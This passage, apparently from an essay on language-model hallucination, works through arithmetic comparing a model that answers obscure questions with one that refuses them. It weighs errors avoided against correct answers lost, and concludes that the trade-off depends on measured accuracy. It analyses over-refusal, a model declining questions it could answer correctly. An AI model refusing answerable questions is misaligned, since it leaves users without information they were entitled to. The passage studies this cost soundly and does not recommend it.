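However, many of the refusals may prevent errors. A model that treats a law as real can still give the wrong year, and Model B probably refuses the questions that Model A is most likely to get wrong. Suppose Model A answers every question that Model B answers, plus the 2,970 others, and is right on 70 percent of those others. Model B then avoids 891 wrong answers about real things as well as the 18 fabrications, and gives up 2,079 right answers. The number of right answers lost per error avoided falls from 165 to about 2.3, close to the penalty that Kalai and colleagues' formula gives for a threshold of 70 percent. If Model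 A were right on 95 percent of the extra questions, the number would be about 17.

The choice between the two models therefore depends mainly on how often Model A is right about obscure real things. Researchers can estimate that only by asking it about real things and checking its answers.
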